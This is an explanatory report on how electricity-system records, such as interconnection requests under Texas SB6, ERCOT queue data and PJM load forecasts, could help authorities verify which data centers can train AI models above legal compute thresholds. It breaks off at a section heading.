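# Utility, interconnection and grid-operator records as data for oversight of AI training

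## What the electricity system records about a data center

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their electricity demand is hundreds of megawatts (MW; one megawatt is a million watts). To plan a connection that large, a utility has to learn where the site will be, how much power it will need and when. Once the site is running, the utility has to measure how much power it uses. Electricity companies and their regulators therefore have records on nearly every large AI facility, though these records were designed for billing and reliability, not for overseeing AI.

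Governments have begun to regulate the AI models that take the most computing to train. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers by running it over huge amounts of data, usually for weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. The European Union, California and New York all attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. An authority enforcing such a law would want to know where the large computing sites are, who uses them, how much computing they can do, and whether a given training run has passed the threshold. The developer can answer all of these questions, but electricity records are of interest because someone else keeps them.

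### Who oversees whom

A data center deals first with a utility, which owns the local wires and sends the bill. In much of the United States, a separate grid operator balances supply and demand across a region. PJM covers the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest, and ERCOT covers most of Texas. The West outside California has almost no regional grid operators, and each utility there runs its own process.

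State and federal authorities share the regulation of these companies. WIRAB, a body that advises federal authorities on the western grid, describes the division in its *Technical Resource for State Regulators on Large Load Interconnections* (2026). A state's utility commission regulates retail service, which covers who may serve a large customer, at what rates and under what contract. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission and wholesale power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards and enforces them under FERC's oversight, but the standards bind only companies on its register, and data centers are generally not on it. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to draft standards for computing loads, and criteria for registering them, by the end of the year.

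Until such standards take effect, the information a data center must hand over depends mostly on the utility's connection rules and its contract with the utility. The utility commission could in principle ask for more, but nearly every western commission that answered WIRAB's survey defers to the utility on technical studies, because it lacks staff engineers and the utilities' study process is opaque. States have even less oversight of municipal and cooperative utilities, and in some western states large loads have moved into those utilities' territory. An overseer who wants details about one site would usually have to go to the utility.

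The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistics agency for energy, collects data but does not regulate. *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's paper for an advocacy group that wants mandatory reporting by data centers, traces the agency to the 1973 oil embargo, when the government found that it had no credible energy statistics of its own. The EIA's data center survey is so far a voluntary pilot.

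### From land purchase to operation

Under most definitions in use, a 100 MW data center is a large load, meaning a customer big enough to need its own grid study. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compares seven utilities and grid operators. It reports cutoffs of 50 MW at Dominion in Virginia and 75 MW at ERCOT, while three of the seven set no fixed number.

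The first public record of a data center is usually a deed at the county recorder's office, followed by a zoning application with a site plan. These records give the exact location but are less reliable for identifying the owner, since developers often buy the land through a company formed for the purpose.

The developer also files an interconnection request, an application to connect to the grid that states the facility's size, location and planned connection date. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that most utilities have handled these requests one at a time, with no standard queue, and that the public can often learn little about which projects are waiting or their developers, locations and sizes. There are also more requests than data centers that will be built, because waiting for grid upgrades can take five to seven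 years, so developers apply in several places and build wherever power arrives soonest. Some analysts cited in the paper estimate that there are up to ten times as many requests as data centers that will ever exist. Texas now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within the state.

A request for power becomes better evidence of future demand as it moves through the utility's process. During the grid study, AEP asks for a schedule of the steps in which demand will rise, and Ameren asks for a ten-year forecast. The developer then signs a supply contract, which commits it financially. According to WIRAB, these contracts increasingly run for 10 to 15 years and require the customer to pay for 80 to 90% of the agreed capacity even if it goes unused. One Midwestern utility's forecast of large loads fell by more than half after a tariff with firm commitments took effect, which suggests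 that much of the earlier forecast came from requests that developers weren't ready to commit to.

The utility also adds the project to its load forecast, though practice varies. In a survey of 24 utilities that Powell and colleagues cite, ten counted the full capacity that data centers had requested, eight used a reduced figure, and six left the requests out. If the site will have its own turbines or backup generators, the developer normally needs an air permit, and the permit file describes the machines.

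Once the site is running, the utility measures it at up to three speeds. A revenue meter totals energy use over intervals of minutes for billing. Telemetry goes to control rooms every few seconds; ERCOT requires a reading at least every ten seconds. The fastest instruments, such as power-quality monitors and synchrophasors, record voltage and current many times a second, but not every site has them. Of the seven organisations that Zahedi and colleagues compared, only Dominion and Southern Company explicitly require permanent power-quality monitoring at the connection point. Dominion's rule calls for at least 90 days of stored logs, so high-resolution records of a training run from last year may no longer exist.

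| Step | Record | Who holds it | Detail in place and time | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | Deed, site plan | County or city | Exact parcel; one-off | Usually, though the buyer's name may be a shell company |
| Application | Interconnection request | Utility, sometimes grid operator | One site; planned size and start date | Seldom by name |
| Grid study | Ramp schedule, electrical models | Utility, grid operator | One site; demand by stage, simulated response to faults | Rarely |
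| Supply contract | Capacity, term, minimum payments | Utility; in some states also the utility commission | One site; terms lasting years | In part, often with redactions |
| Planning | Load forecast | Utility, grid operator | Utility territory or region; yearly | Totals yes, customers mostly no |
| On-site power | Air permit | State or local environmental agency | Each generator or turbine | Usually |
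| Billing | Revenue meter data | Utility | Connection point; minutes | No |
| Control room | Telemetry | Utility, grid operator | Connection point or substation; seconds | No |
| Disturbance analysis | Power-quality logs, synchrophasor data | Utility, grid operator | Connection point or nearby; fractions of a second | No |
| Statistics | EIA surveys | EIA | Collected by facility | Mainly as aggregates |

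The public records in this inventory give a site's location and roughly how large it is meant to become, while the records that show what the site does are confidential. Company reports do not supply this missing information, because most large operators publish one electricity total for the whole firm. A 2024 study cited by Maksimov found that, of thirteen major operators of AI data centers, only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately.

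### What the AI laws ask of developers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. None of these duties requires developers to provide electricity data or the location of a data center.

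The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two thresholds. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced that January, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The statement covers the company's names, its offices in the state, its main owners and its contact persons, but it too omits computing sites and power use.

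The New York bill lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them. A definition based on a count of operations is hard for others to verify because only the developer sees the count.

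The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the law presumes that a model above this threshold carries systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting it. Annex XI of the AI Act, in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, also requires developers to document the computing used in training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption".

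A developer's figure for a model's energy use is a weak independent check. No utility account corresponds to a single model, so there is no meter reading to compare the figure with. A developer who does not know the energy use may estimate it from the computing resources, and that estimate cannot then be used to test whether the computing was stated correctly. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office receives the figure only when it asks for it. The measurement method is also unsettled. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study, procured by the Commission, that is meant to help build a measurement framework.

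### From megawatts to operations

The European Commission (2025), in an annex to its guidelines for developers, gives a formula for estimating training computing from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. An electricity record contains none of these directly, but it does allow an estimate of N. The estimate is the site's power divided by an overhead factor, which accounts for cooling and losses, and then by the power needed per chip, including its share of server and network power.

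If the 100 MW site has an overhead factor of 1.25, it has 80 MW for computing. At 1.6 kilowatts (kW) per accelerator, that is enough to run 50,000 accelerators. If each performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the site performs 2×10^19 a second and takes five million seconds, or about 58 days, to perform 10^26. It reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about six days.

A revenue meter records energy, and running at 100 MW for 58 days uses about 139 gigawatt-hours (GWh). On these assumptions, a site of any size that has used less than that cannot have reached 10^26 operations.

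The result depends heavily on these assumptions, though. The useful speed above is about 40% of the peak that the European Commission gives for Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second), while the Commission's worked examples use 50%. A newer chip might have 2.5 times the H100's peak speed and use 2 kW, roughly like Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. The table applies these changes to the starting case and keeps the site at 100 MW.

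| Case | Accelerators | Useful operations per second, each | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50,000 | 4.0×10^14 | 58 |
| Computing gets 60% of site power | 37,500 | 4.0×10^14 | 77 |
| Computing gets 95% of site power | 59,000 | 4.0×10^14 | 49 |
| H100 at 50% of peak | 50,000 | 4.9×10^14 | 47 |
| H100 at 30% of peak | 50,000 | 3.0×10^14 | 78 |
| Newer chip at 50% of peak | 40,000 | 1.2×10^15 | 23 |
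| Newer chip, 8-bit arithmetic | 40,000 | 2.5×10^15 | 12 |

Overhead affects the estimated time least. Maksimov puts the computing equipment's share of a data center's energy at 60 to 95%, and going from the bottom of that range to the top only shortens the time from 77 days to 49. Chip generation and number format matter more. Going from the H100 to the newer chip halves the time. Chips also do roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. The energy needed for 10^26 operations falls from about 187 GWh in the slowest row to 28 GWh in the fastest.

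The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest, whereas the European Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%. Knowing the chip and the number format would remove most of this spread. The utility's file is unlikely to contain either, because the connection requirements that Zahedi and colleagues compared concern electrical behaviour.

Power data are better suited to setting an upper limit on how much training a site could have done. An overseer can assume that the site ran the most efficient chips on the market at full capacity on a single job, then check whether it could have reached the threshold. A 5 MW data center would need more than three years in the starting case and about eight months in the fastest one, so it can be ruled out for a three-month run. A 100 MW site can't be ruled out in either case, and it could reach the EU's threshold in between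 a day and about a week.

However, the ceiling does not hold for sites with behind-the-meter generation, which is power made on the customer's side of the utility meter. The meter does not record this power as consumption, so a site with its own turbines can compute far more than its bill suggests. Only the air permit or the fuel supply would reveal this.

### The user, the model and the purpose

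Even a perfect power record does not identify who is using the chips. The utility knows who signed the contract, but that customer may be a landlord who leases the data halls to a cloud company, which rents its chips to an AI developer.

Estimating the computing used to train a model from electricity records is harder still. California counts all the training that went into a model, and a developer can do the first part at one site and the reinforcement learning at another months later, so no single meter would register the total. Meters also record the power used for safety evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, which the European Commission excludes from its count.

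A data center's power use gives at least a clue to what its computing is for. Maksimov describes training as a load that can jump or drop in under a second, as the machines alternate between computing and saving their progress, while inference (running a finished model for its users) is steadier and follows the users' day. The difference is probably less clear than that. Zahedi and colleagues attribute sudden spikes to real-time inference as well as to training, and utilities increasingly want such loads smoothed before they reach the grid, which would blur the pattern further. Revenue meters average out the swings, so telling training from inference would require fast recorders, which many sites lack.

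## Texas: interconnection requests under Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6 governs what a large customer's interconnection request must contain. The state enacted the law in June 2025, and it covers any new or expanded connection that would take demand at a single site above 75 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The law directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas to write the rules. ERCOT adds detail in its own planning rules, which the commission must approve. FERC plays little part because ERCOT's grid lies almost entirely within the state.

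The legislature chose the 75 MW threshold with the transmission grid in mind, and sites below it can still train large models. ERCOT (2026) told the commission in August that its April list had 157 data center and cryptocurrency loads between 25 and 75 MW, with a combined demand of about 8,766 MW, or an average of 56 MW each. A data center of that average size, filled with H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half months. Sites with no grid connection also generally fall outside ERCOT's process, according to the American Public Power Association.

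### What the customer discloses

The law's requirements are in section 37.0561 of the state's Utilities Code. In the House committee's text of the bill, the Texas Legislature told the commission to make every customer above the threshold do the following:

- tell its utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas
- describe any on-site backup generation that cannot export power to the grid and can carry at least half of the site's demand
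- pay a flat fee of at least $100,000 for a first screening study
- prove site control, through ownership, a lease or another legal interest in the land
- make a financial commitment before the utility asks ERCOT to review grid upgrades on its behalf

The customer also states its peak demand and a schedule for reaching it, which ERCOT calls a load commissioning plan.

The backup generation disclosure is the most useful of these for estimating computing, because the utility's meter doesn't measure power from backup generators. Utilities must pass the information on to ERCOT. But the disclosure covers which generators are on the site, not how many hours they run, and a 1,000 MW campus with 400 MW of backup generators would fall below the 50% disclosure threshold.

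The commission's rule on connections is 16 Texas Administrative Code (TAC) §25.194. According to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, the commission voted on March 12, 2026 to publish a draft. It adopted the rule on September 18, and DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that it had relaxed some of the draft's standards. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) lists the main terms. The commission dropped a proposed non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt and set a flat charge of $100,000 to begin a study. A customer can also fall up to 24 months behind its connection schedule before the utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT.

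Both changes make a request less informative. The abandoned fee would have cost a 1,000 MW campus a nonrefundable $50 million. Under the flat charge, larger requests cost less per megawatt to start, at $100 for that campus and about $1,333 for a 75 MW site. A developer that has dropped a project without announcing it can keep the reserved capacity for two years after the project should have begun drawing power.

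A separate rule, 16 TAC §25.370, governs which large loads ERCOT may include in its demand forecast. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) said the rule was meant to exclude "phantom" load. To be included under the proposal, a project would need either an interconnection agreement or a utility officer's letter supported by evidence such as financial commitments, site control and disclosure of duplicate requests. As of October 2025, the commission had published the draft and expected to adopt a final rule by March 2026. ERCOT already expected further revisions to §25.370 when it drafted its new study process in spring 2026.

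### The clause on similar requests

A utility that knew of every duplicate request could reduce its forecast accordingly. Under the House committee's text, a customer must disclose whether it "is pursuing a substantially similar request for electric service in this state", but only if approval of the other request would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The disclosure may also "withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details".

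The minimum answer is therefore close to a yes or a no. A utility might learn that its customer has a second request somewhere in Texas without learning where it is, how large it is or which utility received it. The duty to disclose also depends on the customer's own intentions, so a developer that says it means to build both campuses has nothing to disclose.

Rival developers create a bigger gap. If three developers each plan a campus in the hope of signing the same AI company as a tenant, all three can truthfully answer no, although at most one will get that tenant. The question also excludes requests in other states, so a developer comparing a site near Dallas with one in Ohio does not have to mention Ohio. An earlier Senate version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, covered requests "inside or outside this state", but it also barred the commission from requiring project-specific details.

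The same clause requires the commission to bar utilities from selling, sharing or disclosing the information customers submit under it. The only exceptions are for the commission and ERCOT, and both must protect the information's confidentiality. A later subsection gives ERCOT access to any other information the utility collects under the connection standards, and exempts the customer-specific part from the Texas public-records law. The bill gives no access to cities, federal agencies or offices that supervise AI developers, so they would have to use their own powers to obtain the information.

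### Why a request is weak evidence

ERCOT's queue of large loads grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 (one gigawatt is 1,000 MW) to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), the queue had passed 474 GW by August 2026, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served, and data centers made up about 90% of the new requests.

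Very little of the requested load is running. In its overview of July's operations, ERCOT (2026) counted 9,456 MW of large loads with approval to energize, meaning permission to start taking power. That is about 2% of the August queue. Each site's highest demand in July added up to a total of 4,370 MW, less than 1% of the queue.

The latest full breakdown by status that ERCOT (2026) gives is for April, when the queue stood at 445.8 GW.

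| Status in April 2026 | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Interconnection agreement requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

(The operating figure here is higher than July's because it adds up each site's all-time peak, not its peak for one month.)

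ERCOT's engineers have not examined most of the projects in the queue. Until the 2026 reforms, a company could join it by filling out an information form, as ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* describes. Jeff Billo, ERCOT's vice president for interconnection, told its board that the vast majority of requests had no studies. In many cases ERCOT had only minimal information, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes one jump in the total to many requests from a single utility, Oncor. Such a jump may partly reflect when the utility submitted its paperwork rather than new plans.

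Some of these requests are duplicates from developers shopping around for power. Others are speculative, meaning the developer lacks something it needs to build. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* notes that a project can have land, a capacity target and a request but still lack financing, a transmission solution or a committed customer. Disclosing similar requests does not expose such a project, because the developer may have made only one request. Financial security helps more, but under the House committee's text the utility must refund it, less any amounts owed, if the customer withdraws.

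The absence of a request is better evidence than the presence of one, because a grid-connected site of 75 MW or more cannot lawfully start up in ERCOT's territory without going through the interconnection process. ERCOT should therefore have a file on every such site before it opens. An overseer with access to those files would have a list of candidates that is far too long but probably close to complete for large grid-connected sites.

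### From single studies to batches

Under the old process, each utility studied its large loads one at a time and sent the results to ERCOT for approval. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explains that this failed because there were so many requests that utilities had to coordinate with one another and repeat completed studies, and the backlog kept growing. The commission approved a replacement on June 18, 2026, effective July 11. ERCOT will now study many loads together and divide the available transmission capacity among them.

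ERCOT sorts the requests in Batch Zero, the one-time transitional round, into three groups. Base loads are already running or far enough advanced that ERCOT takes their demand as given. Studied loads compete for the remaining capacity, and the rest wait for a later batch. After the study, each customer learns how many megawatts it can have in each of the next six years and has 30 days to sign an interconnection agreement. A further study identifies which grid upgrades to build, with a report due by June 1, 2027.

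One route to base-load status is open to sites not yet running, and it requires much more than the old information form did. The developer must already have a complete set of interconnection studies and must swear before a notary that it has ordered all equipment with a lead time of 18 months or more. It must also be the end customer or have a binding contract with one that runs for at least five years from the date the site should reach full demand. The contract requirement addresses the problem of rival developers requesting power for the same customer, since an AI company is unlikely to sign such terms for three campuses when it needs one. The developer must also post security for grid upgrades, which can be a guarantee from a parent company with an investment-grade credit rating, so a large technology company may not have to set aside any cash.

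ERCOT can ask for the documents behind these sworn statements, such as purchase orders, construction contracts, organization charts and ownership papers. If a statement turns out to be materially false, the project loses its place in the batch. Developers also submit computer models to show how their sites will behave electrically. By August ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18% acceptable on first review.

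On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott interrupted the process by ordering an audit of every data center advancing through it. The order covers projected annual and peak electricity use, on-site generation, cooling technology, water use, public subsidies and "the ownership and controlling interests in the project". Several of these details would help someone estimate computing capacity, although none identifies the chips. Annual energy divided by peak power shows how steadily the operator expects to run the site, and the cooling technology gives a rough idea of the power overhead.

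ERCOT stopped approving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines for energization while it checks the Batch Zero projects. The pause affects 17 sites that had finished every step except this approval, and their planned peak demand totals 6,608 MW. ERCOT is sending questions through the utilities, and it can inspect sites that want to start before April 2027. Projects that do not respond lose their place in Batch Zero. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* describes Batch Zero as a way to refine how ERCOT studies some 1,800 waiting projects. ERCOT planned to file two reports on December 10, 2026, one on eligibility and one on community impact, a week before the commission's meeting. In August, according to Utility Dive, ERCOT did not yet know how long the audit would delay the batch study, whose results had been due on April 9, 2027.

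### ERCOT's confidentiality rules

ERCOT has its own confidentiality rules in addition to the statute. Its planning guide classifies any customer-specific information that a utility submits about a large load as Protected Information, which ERCOT's protocols keep confidential. Routine correspondence about these projects goes through an email list open only to ERCOT and the relevant utilities' staff.

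ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Report* (2025) gives the reasoning: information about a customer belongs to that customer, so ERCOT may publish it only in aggregate. The document sets the rules for a monthly public report on the queue, which must break down the requests by:

- zone of the grid
- utility
- type of load, such as data center or steel mill
- size range
- date of submission and requested start date, by quarter
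- status
- whether the site shares a location with a power plant

The report leaves out names, addresses and exact sizes. ERCOT should combine data for a load type only if that type has at least five customers, and it may merge categories or leave them blank to avoid identifying anyone.

Companies in the queue helped shape the report. A representative of residential consumers and the state's Office of Public Utility Counsel proposed it. Google then rewrote the list of categories and the language on customer data, and the data center developer Lancium revised Google's draft. After further changes by the utility Oncor and the electricity retailer Reliant, ERCOT's stakeholder committees endorsed the resulting version.

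According to Power Magazine's *Texas Mandates Cryptomining Registration, Power Demand Reporting, to Bolster Grid Reliability*, Texas requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW to register with the state if they can interrupt at least a tenth of their load. Each year they report their location, ownership, form of business and electricity demand. The rule does not cover AI data centers, but the commission could use the same form for them if it had the authority.

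A data center that connects at an existing power plant can be more visible in public records, because the commission may have to approve the arrangement in a separate case. In July 2026 the commission issued a final order requiring an AI data center next to a wind farm to cut its demand quickly in grid emergencies (Wilden 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). Such a case publicly identifies a single site, which the queue report is designed not to do.

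### A 1,000 MW campus

Suppose a newly formed company asks a Texas utility for 1,000 MW in January 2027 for a campus it plans to lease to a cloud provider. The company has missed Batch Zero, so this example assumes that the next batch applies the base-load tests to it and then allocates capacity as Batch Zero does. The example also assumes that the governor's pause has ended.

| Step | Utility | ERCOT | Commission | Public |
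|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Applicant, site, size, start date; whether a similar Texas request exists | A queue entry, perhaps with little detail | Queue totals; the similar-request disclosure if the utility passes it on | The queue grows by 1 GW |
| Readiness check | Proof of site control, backup generation, security, sworn statements | The same disclosures; contracts and ownership papers on request | ERCOT's reports, including confidential versions | Totals by status, utility and zone |
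| Batch study | Megawatts allocated for each of six years | The same, for every site in the batch | Planned grid upgrades and their cost | Possibly the upgrades, without the customer's name |
| Agreement and construction | Signed capacity and schedule; progress on the connection | Updated schedule; possibly a site inspection | Reports on the batch as a whole | A building site; a change of status in the totals |
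| Approval to energize | Approved start date | Results of a stability study; its own approval | Approved total | The approved total rises by up to 1 GW |
| Operation | Metered use | The site's peak demand and control-room readings | Combined demand of all large loads | Combined demand of all large loads |

At the application stage, the public may have no other record of the campus. In Batch Zero, a developer could prove site control with an option to buy the land, so the county office may not have a deed yet. The new entry would not stand out in the queue, because Henry, in *Large Load Update*, counted 80 projects above 1 GW when the queue's total had only just passed 200 GW.

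ERCOT might first learn who will use the site at the readiness check. Until then, its file may contain only the name of a shell company. The contract with the end customer would identify the cloud provider, but it might not identify the AI developer renting the provider's chips.

Suppose ERCOT's capacity schedule allocates the campus 300 MW in the first year and the full 1,000 MW by the sixth. With H100-class chips running at 40% of peak speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days at 300 MW and about six days at full size. A developer could therefore train a model above California's threshold there from the first year, and an overseer would learn little more on that point from the later stages of the schedule. The dates are more useful, because ERCOT and the utility can use them to estimate when such training could begin.

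Outsiders may be able to identify the campus when ERCOT approves it, despite the confidentiality rules. Approving the full 1,000 MW at once would raise July's approved total by more than a tenth, and few other sites of that size would be ready to start in the same month. A reporter who had seen the construction could make a fair guess that the increase came from this campus. Smaller sites, or a campus approved in stages, would be harder to identify.

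Suppose the cloud provider backs out after the agreement is signed. The utility would soon notice that nobody was building. Under the September rule, though, it would not have to report the unused capacity to ERCOT until the project was two years behind schedule, and the public totals could include the full 1,000 MW until then. If the same developer had also applied for 1,000 MW in another part of Texas as a fallback, those totals would include 2,000 MW for a single unbuilt campus.

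## PJM: data centers in the load forecast

PJM's utilities receive duplicate and speculative requests just as Texas utilities do, but PJM has to turn them into a forecast. Every year it predicts how much electricity each part of its region will need over the next 20 years. Utilities report data center demand, and PJM decides how much of it to include. The amount it adds for data centers is called a load forecast adjustment.

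PJM (2026) published its latest load forecast on January 14, projecting a summer peak of about 156 GW in 2026 and 222 GW in 2036. Data centers account for nearly all the near-term growth. According to Modo Energy's *Data centers define PJM's 2046 load forecast*, PJM's data center adjustments grow by 35.1 GW between 2026 and 2031, while total peak demand grows by 34.6 GW, so the peak would fall slightly without them.

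### The statistical model

PJM divides its region into zones, which mostly follow the territories of its utilities. For each zone it estimates 24 regression models, one for each hour of the day. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) gives their general form:

load = Σ (B_v × v)

Each v is a variable, such as the temperature, the day of the week or an index of household and business electricity use. Each B_v is the weight that best fits past demand. PJM runs the models with the weather of 31 past years, shifting each year's weather by up to six days in either direction. This produces 31 × 13 = 403 simulations of every forecast year, and PJM uses the median peak as its main forecast.

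The models can't predict the load of a campus that has no history. Existing data centers cause a different problem. Their past growth is already in the data, so PJM would count some of it twice if it simply added the utilities' figures. A presentation by a PJM forecaster explains the solution (Mooney (2026), in *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*). Where a zone already has data centers, PJM subtracts their hourly load from the zone's history and their monthly use from the EIA's figures for commercial customers. It fits the models to what remains, then adds all the existing and new data center load it has accepted.

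Utilities in the AEP, Dominion, northern Illinois and New Jersey zones supply the hourly data center readings that PJM needs for its load forecast. The supplement describes these readings as "aggregate" or "cumulative", so PJM probably receives one total for each utility's data centers rather than a reading for each site.

PJM publishes two versions of the adjustment. The first is the total data center load, and the second is only the amount above what the models would have predicted if PJM had left the data centers in the load history. If PJM accepts 12,000 MW for a zone and the models would have predicted 6,000 MW of that from past growth, the first version is 12,000 MW and the second is 6,000 MW. Someone estimating computing capacity needs the total.

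### Evidence and discounts

Each July PJM asks utilities which large loads they expect. The utilities reply in September and present their requests to PJM's Load Analysis Subcommittee, and PJM announces its preliminary decisions in November.

For the 2026 forecast, PJM counted a project as firm if it had either an electric service obligation or a construction commitment. An electric service obligation requires the customer to build the facility and should commit the customer to paying for the power requested. A construction commitment requires the utility to build the transmission equipment. This commitment is weaker evidence about the customer, because PJM also accepts an indication that the work is in the utility's capital plan, and the customer may not have paid anything.

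PJM then reduced the requests, following rules that Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, sets out zone by zone:

- PJM counts 70% of the capacity a data center requested, unless the utility has data that support another figure.
- A site takes at least 36 months to reach full demand.
- Non-firm projects usually count for nothing before 2030 and for half from then on.
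- In most zones, PJM cuts non-firm load further to fit national projections of data center growth.

Under these rules, a firm request for 1,000 MW adds 700 MW to the forecast once the site has had three years to grow. A non-firm request of the same size adds nothing before 2030 and at most 350 MW afterward. The non-firm discount allows for projects that will be late or never happen. PJM doesn't expect each campus to be half built, so the discount is useful for estimating a zone's total load but not much use for estimating the load at any one site.

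PJM uses the national projections as a ceiling. It estimated that its region had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025, and concluded that growth of up to about 30 GW by 2030 was plausible. According to Modo Energy, the utilities had requested roughly 60 GW for 2030, of which PJM accepted 34 GW. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, had called the requests "gargantuan" and warned that the forecast would lead to billions of dollars in costs.

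PJM is asking utilities for more detail about large loads for the 2027 forecast, due in January. The new items include the facility's owner and location, the status of its site control and permits, its financial responsibilities and any related local transmission projects (PJM, 2026). The new form also has separate sheets for existing and planned large loads, according to *Updated Large Load Adjustment Request Template* (Mooney, 2026). If utilities fill it in completely, PJM will have a list of large data centers across its region with their owners and locations. However, the owner may be a landlord, and PJM's list of items does not include the tenant.

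The public is unlikely to see these forms. Draft edits to PJM's forecasting rules in *Manual 19* (2026) add an "NDA equivalent agreement", presumably so that utilities can share details they have promised developers they will keep secret. State officials may see more, since PJM plans an informal state review of the submissions. PJM also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to make an independent forecast. *LAS Meeting* (Stover and Patria, 2026) describes combining a regional estimate with one built up from individual projects, so the consultancy has its own project list.

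### Dominion and AEP in megawatts

The Dominion zone covers much of Virginia, including the world's largest cluster of data centers. The AEP zone covers parts of Ohio and several neighboring states. In its May accuracy report, PJM (2026) compares the data center load at the July 2025 peak with its earlier forecast and gives each zone's share of the adjustments in later years. The 2030 megawatt figures below are estimates, calculated by multiplying those shares by Modo Energy's 34 GW total.

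| July peak | Dominion zone | AEP zone |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, forecast | 4,970 MW | 1,761 MW |
| 2025, measured | 5,563 MW | 1,726 MW |
| 2026, forecast | 61.6% of PJM's total | 23.5% |
| 2030, forecast | 35.8%, or about 12,200 MW | 22.3%, or about 7,600 MW |
| 2035, forecast | 32.5% | 23.6% |

Dominion's share falls because other zones grow faster, though its own load still roughly doubles by 2030.

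Readers can learn almost nothing about individual sites from these figures. Dominion's utility alone has about 52 data center customers, and three electric cooperatives report data center load in the same zone. The zone's measured load in July 2025 was 593 MW above the forecast, equal to almost six 100 MW data centers. A campus large enough to train a frontier model could open or close without standing out from the forecasting error. The totals also combine AI sites with ordinary cloud computing sites.

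### Zones with one large customer

A zone total reveals much more when it covers only one customer. PJM withholds the July 2025 measurement for the BGE zone, around Baltimore, because it is "attributable to a single large load customer". Readers can tell from this explanation that PJM has data for one such customer there. PJM still published its earlier forecast of 12 MW for the same month.

The other zones' figures narrow the range further. Dominion's 5,563 MW was 68.1% of PJM's measured total, so the total was at most about 8,175 MW. The four zones with published measurements add up to 8,167 MW, which leaves at most about 8 MW for the Baltimore customer, unless PJM left that customer out of the total. An 8 MW site would take about two years to perform 10^26 operations with H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

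Duquesne Light's zone around Pittsburgh appears to have only one planned project, because Mooney's 2025 slides use the singular "project" for it. PJM counted 70% of the project's requested capacity, halved the result and applied no national scaling, so an outsider can reverse the calculation. PJM's chart of the zone's adjustment has a scale from 50 to 80 MW. If the adjustment were 80 MW once the site reached full demand, the developer would have requested 80 / (0.7 × 0.5), or about 229 MW. With the same chips, a site using all of that power would perform 10^26 operations in about 25 days. The forecast does not identify the owner or the address, but a reporter looking for a planned data center of about that size near Pittsburgh would have few candidates.

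PJM used to describe some individual projects in the text of its load forecast. Its 2014 forecast attributed 120 to 315 MW of new demand in the BGE zone to one undisclosed project under construction, and a 370 MW reduction elsewhere to a smelter. But PJM (2024) adjusted the AEP zone for data centers and "a chip processing plant" together, which makes the plant's demand harder to work out.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

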